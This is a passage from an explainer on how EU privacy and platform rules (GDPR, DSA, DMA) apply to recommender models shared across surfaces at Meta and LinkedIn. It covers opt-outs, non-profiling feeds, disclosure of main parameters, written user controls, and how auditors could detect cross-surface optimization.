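The less personalized option applies to ads, so the same person's organic feed can remain as personalized as before. BEUC cites another ruling, *Schrems v Meta*, in which the Court barred personalized advertising that uses data without any limit on amount, time or type. That ruling may limit the long histories GEM uses for ads, but the Court set no maximum.

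### Does opting out remove someone from a shared model?

Someone's data can affect a shared model in several places, and removing them from one does not remove them from the others.

| Where the data are | How to remove them | Effect on that person's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| History the ranker reads | Leave out events from the other service | Immediate, and possibly large |
| Stored user embedding | Recompute it without those events | After the next update |
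| Future training data | Leave out the person's combined records | Usually very small |
| Parameters already trained | Retrain without the data | Usually very small |

Article 5(2) clearly applies to the first two rows, because reading one person's behavior on two services together combines personal data. It should also cover training examples that join a person's records from both services.

It is much less clear what must happen to a trained model when a user withdraws consent or asks for erasure. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, but people can ask a company to erase their data. EU privacy regulators say that whether a trained model still contains personal data depends on the model. A row in an embedding table that belongs to one user plainly relates to that person, and engineers can delete it. The person's influence on billions of shared parameters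 is hard to isolate. A company that retrains from scratch, as Netflix does every month, can drop the data at the next round, but a model that trains continuously may retain the data's influence for longer.

Even complete removal would not stop a model from applying what it learned from other people. Suppose that, among people who let Meta combine their data, 20% of those who watch nursery-decorating videos on Instagram join a parenting group on Facebook, compared with 1% of everyone else. The model can then treat anyone who watches such videos as a likely parent, even someone whose Facebook activity is kept out of the prediction because they refused to link the two accounts.

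Distillation makes this legal question harder because a teacher trained on Facebook and Instagram data can pass the pattern to a student that uses only Instagram data. It is unclear whether that counts as using personal data across services, since the student never receives anyone's Facebook history. There is a related gap with 360Brew, which LinkedIn trained on the behavior of members outside the EU. That choice would not technically prevent such a model from ranking items for members in the EU.

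### An option without profiling

Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling for each of their recommender systems. Profiling means automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behavior. A list of the latest posts from accounts a person follows is a common alternative. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and Pinterest have to offer such an option. Netflix does not have to, because these rules apply to services that distribute content uploaded by users.

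The DSA is more naturally read as requiring an option not based on profiling for each surface, even if ten surfaces share a network. A company might argue that the ten are one recommender system and need only one option. But the DSA defines a recommender system as one that suggests or orders information in a platform's interface, and a shared network cannot do that without each surface's candidates, value formula and rules. Sharing a network makes the option easier to build, because engineers can give the network an empty history and let it predict what an average user would do.

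Article 38 does not expressly require a choice on one surface to apply to the others. An Amsterdam court partly addressed this in October 2025, in a case brought by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. Its interim order for the Netherlands required Meta to preserve a user's choice of a feed without profiling when the user moves to another section or reopens the app. Meta said it would appeal.

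The article also regulates how a platform orders items, not what it records. If someone chooses a chronological feed and reads several posts about insomnia there, the platform could still add that activity to the history that its notification and video rankers use, where privacy law permits. Opting out on every surface would stop the platform from using profiling to order items, but would not necessarily keep the person's behavior out of training.

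### Can "main parameters" describe a shared model?

Article 27 of the DSA requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. "Parameters" here means criteria such as recency or past likes, not a neural network's weights. Platforms must list the most significant criteria behind a recommendation, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options for changing the parameters.

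A company can describe a shared model this way, but the description may become less informative as the model improves. LinkedIn's Feed SR, for example, relies mainly on a member's history instead of engineered features that a document could list. An accurate description of it might be little more than "what you did before", which would fit both a system that helps people find what they want and one that exploits their weak moments.

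A more useful disclosure would name the surfaces whose data affect the ranking, the actions the model predicts, the weight on each action and the time horizon over which training rewards the model. Companies can measure the importance of each surface by removing its data and checking how much accuracy falls, as Xiaohongshu's engineers did. If another surface's data are among the most significant criteria, Article 27 arguably requires a platform to disclose that. It does not clearly require the platform to disclose numerical weights or the metric used to decide which version of a ranker launches.

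### Controls that users write in words

Some newer controls let people state a preference directly. Instagram's "Your Algo" page accepts written requests about recommendations, and Facebook's "Shape Your Feed" is similar. In July 2026 Meta reported more than 80% retention among people who engaged with the Facebook feature. This suggests they found it worthwhile, but they had chosen to try it, and retention does not measure how closely their feeds followed their requests.

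Meta offers the two controls separately, and it is unclear whether a request on one app affects the other app, notifications or ads. That depends on where engineers apply the request. If someone writes "less about dieting", a filter on the finished Reels list would change only Reels. Adding the request to an embedding that every ranker uses could change every surface, though each ranker would still have to learn how to use it. A shared model therefore makes a single app-wide control easier to build, but a company may still not build one.

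Requests can also reveal more than ordinary behavior does. Someone who asks for fewer gambling videos may be trying to quit. The feed could respect that request while the ads system treats it as evidence of an interest in gambling. A control that works across surfaces would need to pass along both the topic and the user's request to see less of it.

### What auditors and researchers can obtain

The DSA's rules on risk come closest to regulating the combined effect of surfaces. Very large platforms must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from their recommender systems, at least once a year. In July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the addictive design of Facebook and Instagram broke the law, especially because of its effects on children and vulnerable adults, according to Law360's *EU Finds Meta's 'Addictive Design' Breaches Digital Rules*. MediaPost's *EU Commission*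 (2026) lists infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations among the features at issue.

The case shows that regulators can consider several surfaces together without proving that one model controls them. A final decision against a platform can bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which covers a separate case about scam ads.

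Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. Regulators can demand explanations of how a recommender works and how the company tested it. Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks in the EU, and the Commission's 2025 rules list A/B test results as an example of such data. A platform can ask for changes to a request to protect trade secrets or security, and researchers have no clear right to make a company run a new experiment.

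The DMA lets users transfer their data to others, and Meta's tools can send some of it every day for up to a year. Researchers could ask volunteers for their Facebook and Instagram records and combine them. One likely difficulty, addressed in draft guidelines from the EDPB (2025), the board of EU privacy regulators, is that one person's records often contain data about other people. The records would show behavior, but not the scores or goals behind a recommendation.

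Outsiders can test whether information moves between surfaces. They could create matched accounts, have half of them watch running videos, and compare the ads that both groups see. If running ads made up 2% of ads in one group and 6% in the other, detecting the difference would take roughly:

16 × 0.04 × 0.96 / 0.04² = 384 ads per group

The real number would be higher because ads shown to the same account are related. A positive result would show that behavior on one surface affects another, but not that the surfaces share an objective.

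To detect a common goal, an auditor would need the value formula and the predictions that go into it. A feed that also optimizes for other surfaces might score posts like this:

score = value of engagement in the feed + λ × predicted engagement elsewhere

Suppose two posts each have a feed value of 0.20, but one is expected to lead to 0.5 later actions on other surfaces and the other to 0.1. The posts tie if λ, the weight on those later actions, is 0, but if λ is 0.1, the first scores 0.25 and the second 0.21. With enough logged scores, an auditor could estimate λ even if the company had built the second term into a model's training target instead of the formula.

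Even if λ is zero, a company can pursue an app-wide goal by choosing which changes to launch. Auditors would need the results of past A/B tests for each surface, including tests of changes the company rejected. Repeated launches that reduced engagement in the feed but increased total use would be strong evidence of an app-wide goal. Measuring how much joint control adds to such a goal would require the three-version experiment described earlier, which only the platform could run.
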